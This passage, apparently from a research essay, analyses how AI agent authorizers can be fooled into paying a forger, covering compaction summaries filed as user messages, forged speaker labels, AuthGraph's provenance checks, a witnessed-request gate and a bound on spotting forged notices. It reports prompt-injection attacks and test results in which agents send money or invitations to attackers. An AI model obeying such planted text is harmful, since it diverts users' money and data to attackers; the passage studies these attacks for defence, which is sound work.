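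The Human Delegation Provenance protocol records that path as fully as signatures allow. In *HDP*, Dalugoda (2026) describes a token that names the person, states their intent in ordinary language, lists permitted tools and other limits, and carries a signature covering all of this. Every agent that passes the task on adds an entry, called a hop, with a signature that covers all the earlier hops. The recipient then checks the version, expiry time, root signature, hop numbering, hop signatures, number of hops and session. These seven checks take less than two milliseconds in total for a chain of ten hops.

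The rent token would state the intent as "pay the rent to account X" and contain one hop, in which the agent sends 1,100 to X. It would pass all seven checks. Dalugoda notes that the protocol records what the person authorised but doesn't enforce it, and leaves the application to judge whether an action fits the stated intent. The protocol also can't detect when injected text has led a legitimate agent to record a misleading summary of its own action. In the rent case, the summary is accurate and the payment matches the stated intent exactly.

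*Provable Authority* adds a safeguard against differences between what a person approves and what the bank receives. Its software computes a hash of the exact transaction, including the destination account, and the approver signs that hash. In one example, a finance director and a second approver authorise a $60,000 wire to a supplier. If someone changed the supplier's account after the first approval, the hash would no longer match and the approvals would lapse. But if a forged notice had changed the account before either of them looked, both would approve the same wrong destination, and any protection would have to come from the evidence about the payee that the protocol also calls for.

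Surapani and colleagues worry about a person who approves a general goal and gets a specific action they never considered. The tenant's problem is a little different, because the tenant chose the specific action. If "the specific effect" means that 1,100 arrives in account X, the tenant understood and intended it, and a perfect proof of intent would show that. If it means that a thief receives the rent, the tenant did not intend it. A proof in the first sense would mostly help the bank, because it would show that the tenant had authorised the payment and so rule out a refund under the rules for unauthorised payments.

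They argue that more cryptography cannot close the gap, and suggest either asking a human to approve consequential actions or proving formally that the final action falls within the original instruction. Both are sensible ways to restrain an agent that strays from its task. In the rent case the proof is trivial, because the tenant's instruction was to pay X. If asked again, the tenant will approve the payment again unless they learn something new from the question. Mrs Philipp, for example, confirmed both of her payments when her bank telephoned.

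*AI Identity* (2026) discusses the same pattern in an AI agent that an attacker has hijacked by prompt injection. The agent runs in secure hardware that confirms its code is unaltered, and it holds a mathematical proof that it may use a database. The hardware check and the proof both succeed because neither concerns the agent's reasons. In the rent case, the attacker has corrupted the person's reasons instead.

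### Endorsement outside the program

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that labels data and restricts where it can go. A label has a confidentiality part, which limits who may learn a value, and an integrity part, which records how far the program should trust it. The simplest rule, noninterference, forbids secrets from affecting public data and untrusted data from affecting trusted data. Few useful programs can follow this rule. A password checker must let an untrusted guess affect its answer, and the answer reveals a little about the password.

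Programming languages of this kind therefore allow exceptions. Declassification makes data less secret, and endorsement makes it more trusted. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it.

A tenant who copies an account number from a letter into a request endorses it. The number deserves only as much trust as the unverified letter, but once the tenant has typed it, the software trusts it as much as it trusts the tenant. No line of code performs this endorsement, so nobody will find it by reviewing the code. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) proves that, in a program that satisfies its rules, a powerful attacker can achieve no more than a weak one who interacts with the program only where it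 declassifies or endorses data. Programmers can then concentrate their checking on those places, but the tenant's endorsement happens at none of them.

Research on attackers who try to exploit these exceptions may also apply to an attacker who manipulates the person. Zdancewic and Myers introduced a property called robust declassification. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that a program with this property may release secrets, but an attacker must not be able to influence what it releases or whether it does. A program that publishes a secret whenever a variable x is true lacks this property if the attacker can change x.

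Paying rent reveals little, so suppose instead that the forged letter persuades the tenant to have the agent send a passport scan to a new letting agency. The attacker has influenced whether the agent releases the scan. But Myers and colleagues describe an attacker's power by integrity labels, and assume that attackers cannot affect high-integrity data. The software labels the tenant's request as high-integrity, so within the model the attacker has changed nothing and the program is robust. The theorem still holds for the program, but its assumption is false here because the forged letter shaped the tenant's request.

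Nonmalleable information flow adds a restriction on endorsement. Cecchetti and colleagues show why it is needed with a sealed-bid auction in which Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can submit a bid computed as hers plus 1, so he always wins at the lowest possible price. Their remedy, transparent endorsement, allows a program to endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Kanniwadi and Myers call Bob's trick mauling and restate nonmalleable information flow as the requirement that an attacker who can maul data gains nothing over one who cannot.

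The forger knows account X because they control it, so endorsing it is transparent and they don't need to maul anything. The formal rule requires a more trusted source for a more secret value, so a value with no secrecy always satisfies it.

Another condition in the same rule is closer to the rent case. A program may endorse data only in a trusted context, meaning that untrusted data must not have decided whether the program reaches the line that endorses it. The tenant could be modelled as part of the program, with the instruction "if the letter looks genuine, endorse its account number". The rule would reject this program because the look of the letter is untrusted data and decides whether the program endorses the number. The rule would accept a tenant who endorsed the number only after the real landlord had confirmed it through a trusted channel. It would also accept a tenant who copied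 every account number without reading the letter, and reject one who was persuaded by a genuine letter.

So the theory does forbid an attacker's data from influencing the endorser, if the endorser is part of the program and the influence passes through data that the program labels. But the tenant is not part of the program, and the letter's influence on the tenant does not pass through labelled data.

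### Why verification treats both tenants alike

The failures so far have a common explanation, which is a short argument:

1. The outcome of verification depends only on the message, the keys and the policy.
2. An informed user and a deceived user can send the same message, under the same key and policy.
3. Therefore verification gives both users the same outcome.

A system that accepts the request pays the thief, but one that refuses it also blocks a tenant whose landlord really has moved to X. Acting at random doesn't distinguish the two tenants either, because software that accepted this message 90% of the time would do so for both.

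The first premise is almost a description of how the software works. The checkpoint for authenticated prompts uses the signed request, the caller's public key, the policies and a sequence number. Sequence numbers and timestamps differ from one message to the next, but the tenant's beliefs don't affect them. A human delegation token adds an expiry time and a session identifier, which the tenant's beliefs don't affect either.

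One pair of users is enough to establish the second premise, and such pairs are easy to find. Suppose one tenant's landlord has opened account X, another tenant has received a forged notice naming the same account, and both type "pay the rent to account X". Another example is the account number that belongs to a new landlord in one research paper and to an attacker in another.

The argument is compatible with deceived users writing differently from informed ones, for example by mentioning a deadline more often. How much a check could gain from such tendencies is a statistical question. The argument also applies only to systems without further evidence. If the software could check with the bank who owns X, it could treat the two tenants differently, but it would be using evidence about the account, and the signature would not help distinguish them.

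### Spending limits and the drift check

Policy limits contain the damage when a deceived request gets through, and the theorem about shrinking permissions makes this containment dependable, because no chain of derived prompts can exceed the root's limit. But a limit low enough to prevent the loss would also block the legitimate rent payment. If the rent is 1,100 and the limit is 1,500 per payment, the whole rent goes to the thief. The limit would matter only if the letter had asked for more than 1,500. If the tenant pays X for three months before the landlord complains, the loss is 3,300, with every payment within the limit.

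A list of approved payees works better, since it would block X at first. It would also block the landlord's genuine new account, so there has to be a way to add payees. A tenant who believes the letter will use it to add X, and that instruction is also a manipulated request. Rajagopalan and Rao say that their biggest limitation is writing policies, which their system enforces perfectly whether or not they are correct. In their design, a policy can require a signed statement that an earlier step, such as a check on the payee, has taken place. The signature would protect the record of that check, but someone still has to carry it out.

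*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) derives trusted intent from the organisation's rules, the agent's role and the developer's design, and explicitly excludes the user's stated objective from the trusted specification. This seems a good way to stop someone from using a customer-service agent to move money. It seems less useful for an agent whose role is to pay bills, because paying rent is an ordinary task for that agent.

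The other reply, that the drift check measures intent directly, depends on a model's judgement of how close two sentences are in meaning. Rajagopalan and Rao describe the score as deterministic, but this only means that the same pair of texts always gets the same number, which could still be wrong. Their summary classes this layer as advisory, and they call the language model a measurement tool and not a security boundary. Yet semantic drift is one of the six categories with 100% detection, and the paper's list of guarantees describes the protection against it as cryptographic. Cryptography can guarantee that the root text is unaltered, but not that the model's judgement is correct.

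To present such scores more honestly, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes that a system give a plain pass or fail for whether an action obeys the rules, and a separate estimate, labelled as uncertain, of whether it matches the user's intent. The paper's example of the danger is Verifiable Intent, a payment standard from Mastercard and Google whose name suggests that software can settle both questions.

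Better labelling would help when the wording of a request leaves the user's meaning in doubt. The rent request is clear, and a good model would be confident, correctly, that the tenant asked it to send 1,100 to X. The drift check compares the action with the order, but the letter tricked the tenant into giving an order that didn't serve its purpose. An agent that became suspicious and paid the landlord's old account instead would have served that purpose but scored worse on the drift check.

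## Text wrongly treated as the user's own words

A misattributed request is text that a system treats as the user's although someone or something else wrote it. Suppose the tenant never believed the forged letter and never asked for a payment to account X, but the agent's software stores the letter's sentence "pay the rent to account X" among the tenant's messages. The authorizer then treats that sentence as the tenant's instruction and permits the payment.

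Cryptography can repair this failure. If the software tags the tenant's messages as they arrive, using a key the attacker doesn't have, a sentence from the letter such as "send 1,100 to X" will lack a valid tag. The software can then detect that the sentence came from a file and not from the tenant. This check doesn't help when a deceived tenant asks for the payment, because the request really does come from the tenant.

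### Summaries in the user's place

Misattribution can come from compaction, a routine step in long sessions. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session nears that limit, the harness (the program that runs the model and its tools) has a model summarise the earlier conversation, and the agent continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, insert the summary as a user message, though Codex does so only when it compacts locally. The code of eight other harnesses does the same. This practice is consistent with the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which describes the user role as a "catch-all" that can carry other data for the model as well as what people type (OpenAI, 2025).

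The position matters for an authorizer such as Progent, which reads the latest user message as the request. In one example from the study, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains a planted command to pay the attacker. Answering the question requires no payments, so Progent refuses the transfer. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work, and Progent derives a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker. This happens without a malfunction in the summarising model or Progent, because the harness treats the summarising model's quotation of the user as the user's own message.

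Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in live sessions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex. Every time, the summary became the latest user message. The researchers set low limits in many of these sessions to trigger compaction quickly. This changes how often compaction happens, but presumably not where the summary goes.

The researchers ran banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and varied what Progent read, to separate the effect of the text's position from that of the text itself. When the summary was the latest user message, 16 of 30 policies contained the attacker's account number, but none of 28 did when the same summary was supplied as tool output. In a larger run of 100 task-attack pairings, planted attacks succeeded after compaction in 31, compared with 33 when there was no authorizer.

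Those figures come from a setting that favours the attacker. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the summaries. The researchers also changed Progent to derive a new policy for each request. It normally derives one policy per session and so never reads a later summary. The change is reasonable, because an agent limited to the permissions from its first request completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 after the change. However, an authorizer that never updates its policy doesn't have this weakness.

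### Planted commands and plain data

Newer models are much better at noticing planted commands. When GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, 219 of the 220 that kept the attacker's account or address also flagged it, using a word such as "suspicious" or "untrusted". Across the summarising prompts that companies ship with their products, the authorizer's policies contained the attacker's details for 7 of 230 flagged summaries, compared with 349 of 536 unflagged ones. Flagged summaries may differ in other ways too, so the researchers added one warning sentence to existing summaries and changed nothing else. The share of policies containing the attacker's details fell from 61% to 39%.

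In the next test, the command was replaced with a notice that stated an account number but contained no instruction. The two newer models kept the account in 32 summaries and flagged it in 3, and 18 of the resulting policies contained it. Live Claude Code sessions running Claude Opus 5.5 followed the same pattern. The summaries flagged planted commands in 16 of the 17 cases where they kept the account. But when a landlord's notice contained only "Rent account:" and the attacker's number, every summary that kept the number presented it as the notice's rent account. In 4 of 5 sessions, the resulting policy would have let the agent redirect the rent to that account.

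A command addressed to an AI model looks out of place in a landlord's notice, but real landlords often send account numbers, so a summariser that flagged every account number would be useless. Fei and colleagues prove that a system reading only text can distinguish forged records from genuine ones only to the extent that their wording differs.

### Two tests with a notice

In one of two experiments that come close to the rent case, the user asks what a document says, the session compacts, and the user then writes, "Please make the change it asks for". When the document gave the attacker's account or address as plain data, 55 of 80 policies contained it. When the document contained a command instead, 9 of 79 policies contained the account or address. Policies derived from only the user's two messages never did, so it must have come from the compaction summary. It is debatable whether all 55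 policies were mistakes, since the user had asked for the document's change and making it requires looking up the details.

The other experiment, the stated-payee test, removes that doubt because nobody has deceived the user into asking for a change. The user gives the landlord's real account, then asks about a notice that states a different one, and asks for the rent payment only after compaction.

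When GPT-4o derived the policy from the summary, 290 of 320 policies allowed a payment to the attacker's account. When GPT-5.5 derived it from the same summaries, 189 of 320 did. When either model derived the policy from the user's own words, none did. The summary recorded the two accounts next to each other, and the authorizer took both as the user's. An attacker who put a command in the notice would have done worse, because the summaries flagged the command and none of the policies for the rent payment allowed the attacker's account.

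An agent running GPT-5.4 mini read the summary and used these permissions to send the rent to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs. Having the authorizer read only the latest message would not have been enough. That message, "pay this month's rent", does not specify an account, so policies derived from it alone did not restrict the recipient in any session.

### Forged labels, memory files and other agents

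Text can also be attributed to the wrong speaker when a harness summarises a conversation. Some harnesses first turn the whole conversation into one string, with plain-text labels to show who is speaking, and an outside document can imitate such a label. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested five harnesses of this kind and found that a forged approval entered the summary as the user's own in 87–100% of tests. This never happened in four harnesses, including Codex, that store the speaker in a separate field.

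Codex passes one study's test and fails the other's because the two studies examined different stages. It keeps track of who wrote what when it hands the conversation to the summarising model, but then files the finished summary as a user message. A harness needs to get both stages right. Dabirsiaghi recommends altering imitation labels in outside text so that they no longer work as labels. A second safeguard, which compares everything the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages, caught 77% of the forgeries and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content.

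An agent's memory can cause the same problem in a later session. Claude Code loads a project's instruction file as part of a user message at the start of a session, and the agent can edit that file. If a malicious letter gets the agent to write "rent account: X" there, the next session may begin with the attacker's account number among the tenant's instructions. Delegation has a similar effect because when Claude Code passes work to a second agent, it writes the prompt, and the second agent receives it as a user message. Fei and colleagues expect their results to apply to both routes but have not yet measured either in ordinary use.

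Text can be wrongly treated as the user's own words even without an attacker. In one cited report, a Codex user said that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised.

Some products already keep summaries apart from requests. The agent product OpenClaw quotes them as prior context, according to its documentation. Codex's automatic reviewer, Guardian, compares each action that has side effects with what the user authorised, and since 15 October 2026 it has attributed summaries to the assistant. To test this change, Fei and colleagues froze live sessions after a compaction and added the attacker's payment as the next action. With ordinary summaries, the older and newer versions of Guardian each approved 2 of 33 payments where the user had delegated to a landlord's notice, and none of 18 otherwise. The researchers then edited the saved summary to list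 a payment to the attacker as pending "from the user". The older version approved 5 of 33 payments and the newer one none. The numbers are small, but they suggest that this deployed reviewer was considerably harder to fool than the modified Progent, even before the change.

### The witnessed-request gate

The repair that Fei and colleagues propose gives the agent and the authorizer different things to read. The agent still gets the summary, since it needs to know what has happened so far. The authorizer gets only what the user wrote. They call the mechanism a witnessed-request gate, and it works as follows:

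1. When a message arrives from the user, the software attaches a MAC tag, called a witness. It does the same for output from any tool that the operator has chosen to trust.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies every witnessed text unchanged and computes a second tag over the complete, ordered list.
3. Before the authorizer derives a new policy, the gate checks all the tags, confirms that no item is missing, repeated or out of order, and rejects any list it has accepted before.
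4. If every check succeeds, the gate releases the witnessed texts and nothing else. If any check fails, the authorizer installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

In symbols, the two tags are

w = MAC(session, i, source, text)

σ = MAC(session, b, m, R)

where i is the item's number in the session, b is the number of the compaction, m is the number of items witnessed so far and R is the list of items with their witnesses. The two tags use separate keys.

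With only the first tag, an attacker who could write to the saved session might copy a genuine earlier message, such as "pay the deposit to the agency", over a later one, and the copy would still carry a valid witness. The tag on the ordered list prevents this. The count of items deals with omissions, such as an attacker removing the tenant's message "don't pay this month, I've given the landlord cash" before the program made its list.

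The paper proves that the authorizer receives either every witnessed text, exactly and in order, or nothing. The proof assumes that the attacker can't forge a MAC, reach the keys or counters, or write into a channel whose text the software witnesses. An attacker can therefore block the tenant's payment but can't redirect it by shaping the policy.

Without the attacker's account number in its input, the authorizer could include it only by guessing. If a policy has at most ℓ characters and the number has h bits of randomness, the chance of including it is at most

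ℓ² · 2⁻ʰ

because a policy of that length contains at most ℓ² different strings, and each matches the number with probability at most 2⁻ʰ. For a policy of 2,000 characters and an account number of 20 random digits, this is 4 in 100 trillion. The bound doesn't apply if the user has typed the number, as the deceived tenant has.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 attacked sessions, again with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

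| What the authorizer read | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as tool output | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary as tool output | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages | 1 | 26 |
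| Original request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

Moving the summary into tool output also stopped every attack and let the agent complete almost as many tasks as the gate did. The gate's advantage is that the authorizer still has what the user said earlier, including the landlord's account. In a separate run of the stated-payee test, the gate's policy blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the account in the notice. When the user's own words did not specify the recipient, some of the gate's policies still allowed the attacker's call.

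The researchers also attacked the gate in eight ways, including replaying, reordering and deleting messages. In 608 trials, no text supplied by the attacker reached the authorizer. Checking the tags took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request.

A much simpler filter, modelled on Guardian's, passes on every user message that isn't marked as a summary. It gave the authorizer the same text as the gate in all 40 sessions. It failed only when the records passed through a file the agent could write to, because it then accepted replayed messages. Fei and colleagues accept that a harness doesn't need the MACs if it keeps the user's messages out of the agent's reach. Most of the protection thus comes from recording who wrote each message, and cryptography protects that record in storage an attacker might reach.

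Nobody has yet built the gate into a working product. The tests used replayed sessions and did not cover long sessions, teams of agents or memory carried between sessions. If the agent can run code on the same machine, the operator has to isolate the keys and counters from it. The gate also covers only what the user states. When the user lets a document supply the account, someone has to authenticate the document's source.

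### Pasting the notice and writing "do this"

A pasted request is harder to classify. If the tenant copies the landlord's notice into a message and adds "do this", the tenant sends the whole message, but the forger wrote most of it. Fei and colleagues count pasted text as the user's, so their gate would treat the whole message as the user's own words, including any hidden line about the transfer limit.

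AI companies also give their models rules for such text. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives unquoted plain text in a user message the user's authority. Quoted text, text marked as untrusted, images and tool output have no authority unless an instruction with authority delegates it to them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revised version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

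*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. In this document, authority depends on who someone is. Anthropic recognises three kinds of "principals" whom Claude is there to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. Neither a landlord nor a forger is a principal, so the writer of the notice has no authority of their own, wherever the notice appears.

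OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches both lead to the payment. Under OpenAI's rule, a notice in quotation marks has no authority until the tenant delegates it by writing "do this". Without quotation marks, the notice already counts as the tenant's instruction. Under Anthropic's approach, the forger has no authority, but the tenant does and has asked for the change. Any other result would be strange, because most people who paste a notice and write "do this" want the assistant to follow it.

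Read literally, OpenAI's rule gives the hidden line about the transfer limit the user's authority if the tenant left out the quotation marks, which seems to make too much depend on punctuation. But the Spec also tells models to follow the intent behind an instruction, and to disregard an instruction that they suspect is mistaken. A model could reasonably take "this" to mean the change of account that the tenant had read about. A rule based on principals avoids the problem with punctuation, but the model still has to work out which words are the tenant's. This is easy for a paragraph that begins "Dear tenant", but much harder for a line that imitates the tenant, such as "also, please raise my transfer limit to 5,000".

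The 2026 revision gives a model more reason to pause. According to Mowshowitz, it lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk, and says the model should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also has new guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what users intend. An agent that remembers a year of payments to another account would have grounds to ask the tenant about X. It shouldn't quietly pay the old account instead, because the revised Spec warns models against treating a prediction of what the user might decide as "a decision the user has already made". These measures help only if the agent notices something odd and its memory is accurate.

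The message box could provide firmer evidence by recording which characters the tenant typed and which they pasted. The software could then treat pasted text as untrusted and withhold the user's authority from the hidden line, however well it imitated the tenant. The account number would lose that authority too, and the message would become a delegating request. But people also paste their own notes and account numbers they have already checked, and the software would distrust those as well. A tenant who retyped the number from the letter would unintentionally bypass the safeguard.

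### Pre-filled prompts and unseen text

Some assistants accept links that open a conversation with a prompt already in the message box. If the assistant sends the prompt as soon as the tenant clicks the link, the request is misattributed, because the tenant neither wrote it nor agreed to it. If the tenant reads "pay the rent to account X", believes it and presses send, they have adopted the words, and the request is manipulated. A tenant who sees a harmless first line and sends a long prompt without scrolling down falls between these cases, much like Edith, who signed an agreement hidden among her holiday cards.

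Copying has the same weakness. A web page can put something on the clipboard other than the words the reader selected, and copied text can include characters too small or faint to notice. A tenant might select the landlord's genuine account number on such a page, copy it, paste without looking and submit X. The tenant knew who the landlord was and where the money should go, but did not choose X.

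A witness attached at the message box would be valid in all of these cases. The gate's guarantee holds only if no attacker can write into the user's channel, and a link or a clipboard can break that condition before the software computes the first tag. To restore the condition, the software would have to record how text got into the box and withhold the user's witness from anything a link or web page put there, at least until the user had seen the full text and accepted it.

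## Requests that leave a detail to a document

A tenant who writes "pay the rent to the account in the landlord's letter" hasn't given an account number. An authorizer that reads only the tenant's own words has no number to compare with the payment, however well the software protects those words. The authorizer needs a rule for values that come from the letter.

### How AuthGraph checks where a value came from

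AuthGraph, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, has such a rule. For each task, it builds a graph of what the user authorised and a graph of what the agent did, then compares them.

A planning model draws the authorization graph from the user's request and the list of available tools. It sees none of the documents the agent will read, so an attacker who writes one can't influence the plan. The graph sets out the tool calls the task should need. For each sensitive argument, it also names one of four permitted sources:

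- the user's own message
- an exact value, such as an address or a code, in the output of a named tool
- something the agent works out from that output, such as a summary
- any source at all

For the rent request, a sensible plan would be to read the letter, then send money, with the recipient copied exactly from it. If the tenant writes "make the change the letter asks for", the planner can't specify the tool calls in advance, so it marks the step for replanning and lists the tools it may add. Once the agent has read the letter, the planner reads it too and extends the plan using only those tools.

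A second model builds the other graph from the full record of the agent's run, tracing which inputs led to which decisions. Planted text in the record may mislead this model, but Wang and colleagues accept that risk because the final check searches the tools' original output, not the model's account of it.

The checker then goes through both sequences of calls. Once the plan is complete, it blocks any further call to an unplanned tool. It asks a model about other departures from the plan and checks whether each argument came from a permitted source. In the main example, a user asks the agent to read a conference invitation and book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has added a line to a hotel listing telling the agent to use flight code EVIL-123. The plan includes booking a flight, but the code must come from the flight search. That search returned only FL-456 and FL-789, so the checker blocks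 the booking.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent, AuthGraph cut the share of successful attacks from 40% to 1%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 76% of its tasks with AuthGraph and 79% without it. Removing AuthGraph's check on arguments raised the share of successful attacks to 18%.

A forged letter gets past this check because X did come from the letter, so the checker finds it in the text and allows the payment. If there were no exact match, the checker would use a model that is instructed to reject a value only if it can quote an injected instruction demanding that value. The model is also instructed not to judge whether the value serves the user's goal. These limits presumably prevent many false alarms, but a letter that only states an account number contains no instruction for the model to quote. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a false code would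 similarly pass if an attacker corrupted the flight search itself, because the code would come from the right tool.

### The cases AuthGraph leaves out

Wang and colleagues exclude attacks on documents that the user has told the agent to rely on. In their leading example, a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a code repository and says her details are in the folder /user/info. Normally the agent reads her file, finds alice@gmail.com and invites her. In the attack, the file contains an instruction to disregard what came before and invite trustme@gmail.com, and the agent follows it.

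In both runs, the agent reads a file, takes an address from it and sends an invitation. AuthGraph checks only the sequence of tools and the kind of source behind each argument. These are the same in both runs, so it must either allow both or block both. Requiring the user to type the address would stop the attack, but it would also block legitimate requests from users who don't know Alice's address.

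AuthGraph can't separate the runs, but another check might, because the altered file contains a command that a program reading the text could notice. A forged letter with a plausible account number and no command would be harder to detect.

To estimate how often users delegate in this way, Wang and colleagues looked at *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Pairing the tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 test cases. Every task requires the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds, and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a request to log in first. Li and colleagues count only 6 such adaptive tasks among the 97 in the AgentDojo benchmark.

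About 40% of AgentDyn's tasks explicitly tell the agent to trust an outside source. Wang and colleagues report that this led to a missed attack in 2 of 60 samples, and they excluded those two from their results. It is unclear what the 60 samples are, because AgentDyn has 60 tasks but 560 test cases. Including the two missed attacks would raise AuthGraph's reported 2% attack success rate on AgentDyn to about 5% if the rate is based on 60 samples, but only to about 2.4% if it is based on 560.

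Delegation seems ordinary, given the 40% figure. The 2 in 60 is much less informative about forged facts, because AgentDyn's attacks are commands presented as important messages, and most agents ignored them or did something else that gave the attack away. Li and colleagues also limit attacks on web pages to advertising banners, because they think it unrealistic for an attacker to control the main text. That is reasonable for a website the attacker doesn't own, but a forger controls the full text of a letter. The benchmark also instructs agents to finish without asking for confirmation, since many of them stopped to ask, so an agent that might have asked the tenant about X would have had no chance to.

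### Is the payment the user's own decision?

Wang and colleagues argue that the excluded cases are not violations at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. Users may choose whom to trust, just as the owner of a file may choose who can read it.
2. A user who directs the agent to a document chooses to trust its contents for that task.
3. The agent stayed within that choice, so it did nothing unauthorised.
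4. Blocking the action would override the user, and would also spoil the same task whenever the document is genuine.

They conclude that the user is responsible for the harm and that the defence isn't meant to prevent it. They draw on the distinction between discretionary access control, in which owners grant permissions as they see fit, and mandatory access control, in which the system imposes rules that owners can't waive.

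Few would dispute that users may choose whom to trust, but it is less clear what the user chose in these cases. In the repository example the user writes "Invite Alice", but in their argument Wang and colleagues describe a user who tells the agent to invite "the person listed there". Under the second wording, the right person is whoever the file lists. When the user asks for Alice, the file is only evidence of her address, and the user would want the agent to ignore it if a better source gave a different one. An agent that sends the invitation to trustme@gmail.com has therefore followed the file without inviting Alice.

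Besides taking a value from the file, the agent in this example obeyed an attacker's command to disregard the user's request, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection. The claim that the agent stayed within the user's choice would be more convincing if the file only gave a false address for Alice.

Another problem is that trust in a letter is usually trust in its sender. The tenant asked for a payment to the account in *the landlord's* letter, and the landlord didn't write this one, so the request, taken literally, doesn't authorise a payment to X. The comparison with access control supports this reading, since an owner who lets Bob open a file has not given access to an impostor using Bob's name. On this reading, the tenant also differs from Mrs Philipp, who chose the accounts she paid, because the tenant left the landlord to specify the account and a stranger did so instead.

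A user who trusts a document for an address is relying on the document to be right, so that trust doesn't normally extend to a forged address. Wang and colleagues could fairly answer that AuthGraph can't test whether the letter is genuine. That would explain why AuthGraph allows the payment, but it wouldn't make the payment authorised.

Whether a defence overrides the user depends on what it does. Refusing every account number found in a document would override many sensible decisions. If the defence instead paused to say that this account differs from last month's, the tenant would still make the decision. But a defence that asked a question whenever a user delegated would interrupt about 40% of AgentDyn's tasks.

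Even if the user is responsible, that doesn't settle what a defence should do, because who should bear a loss is a different question from who is well placed to prevent it. The UK's reimbursement rules for deceived customers already treat the two separately. Responsibility is a stronger reason to leave a case outside a defence's scope when the user knew the risk, as when someone writes "do whatever my emails say" knowing that anyone can email them.

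Wang and colleagues reply that these cases need a complementary layer that checks content, such as a detector for injected commands or a reputation score for web addresses. This division of labour is sensible, because one component needn't do everything, but it means that AuthGraph's benchmark scores don't justify deploying it alone for delegated payments. A detector might well catch the command in Alice's file, and a reputation score might catch a known malicious site, but a letter that contains only an account number offers little evidence for either check to use.

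### The text-only bound

Fei and colleagues proved a limit on how well any authorizer can do when its only evidence of who wrote which words is the words themselves. Labels that separate the user's messages from tool output don't remove the limit, because a genuine notice and a forged one both arrive as output from the same tool.

The limit depends on how much the two kinds of input differ. Let G(t) be the probability that the authorizer receives text t when the notice is genuine, and F(t) the probability when it is forged. Here t covers everything the authorizer reads, including the user's request. The total variation distance between the two is

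TV(G, F) = ½ Σ |G(t) − F(t)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. This equals the largest gap between the probabilities that G and F give to any set of texts. The distance is 0 if genuine and forged inputs occur with exactly the same probabilities, and 1 if no text could ever be both. It also has a meaning in terms of guessing. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone receives a genuine or a forged notice. The best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 55% when the distance is 0.10.

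Let g be the share of genuine notices whose account the authorizer accepts, and f the share of forged ones. The theorem is

g − f ≤ TV(G, F)

To prove it, let a(t) be the probability that the authorizer accepts the account after reading t. This number lies between 0 and 1, and it is the same whoever wrote the notice, because the authorizer has only t to go on. Then:

1. g = Σ G(t)a(t) and f = Σ F(t)a(t), so g − f = Σ [G(t) − F(t)]a(t).
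2. Texts that are likelier to be forged make this sum smaller, so leaving them out can't reduce it.
3. For the remaining texts, replacing a(t) with 1 can't reduce the sum either.
4. What is left is the sum of G(t) − F(t) over the texts that are likelier to be genuine, which equals TV(G, F).

Swapping G and F gives the same limit on f − g, so the two acceptance rates cannot differ by more than the distance. An authorizer reaches this limit if it accepts exactly the texts that are more likely to be genuine.

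Suppose a bank requires that at least 95% of genuine notices pass, and the distance is 0.10. Then at least 0.95 − 0.10 = 85% of forged notices pass too. The distance would be 0.10 if, for example, 5% of genuine notices and 15% of forged ones mentioned an urgent deadline and they were otherwise alike. Rejecting every notice that mentions an urgent deadline would then pass 95% of genuine notices and 85% of forged ones.

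The result can also be worse than the limit. If 30% of genuine notices and 40% of forged ones mentioned a deadline, the distance would still be 0.10, but rejecting every notice with a deadline would turn away too many genuine ones. To pass 95% of genuine notices, the authorizer would have to accept all notices without a deadline and five in six of those with one, and about 93% of forgeries would get through.

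Such a check looks even worse when forgeries are rare. If one notice in 1,000 is forged, an authorizer that passes 95% of genuine notices and 85% of forged ones will stop roughly 330 genuine notices from landlords for each forgery it stops.

A more capable model can come closer to the limit but can't exceed it. The attacker can reduce the distance by copying real notices. If forged notices have the same format as genuine ones and similar-looking account numbers, and nothing else in the input depends on who wrote them, the distance is zero and the authorizer accepts both equally often. Forged notices that contain commands are still easier to tell from genuine ones, even without compaction. In one test by Fei and colleagues, the user only asked what a notice said. Progent, which can extend its policy using what tools return, extended it to allow a payment to the notice's account in 8 of 80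 sessions when the notice stated the account as data, and in none of 40 when the notice contained a command.

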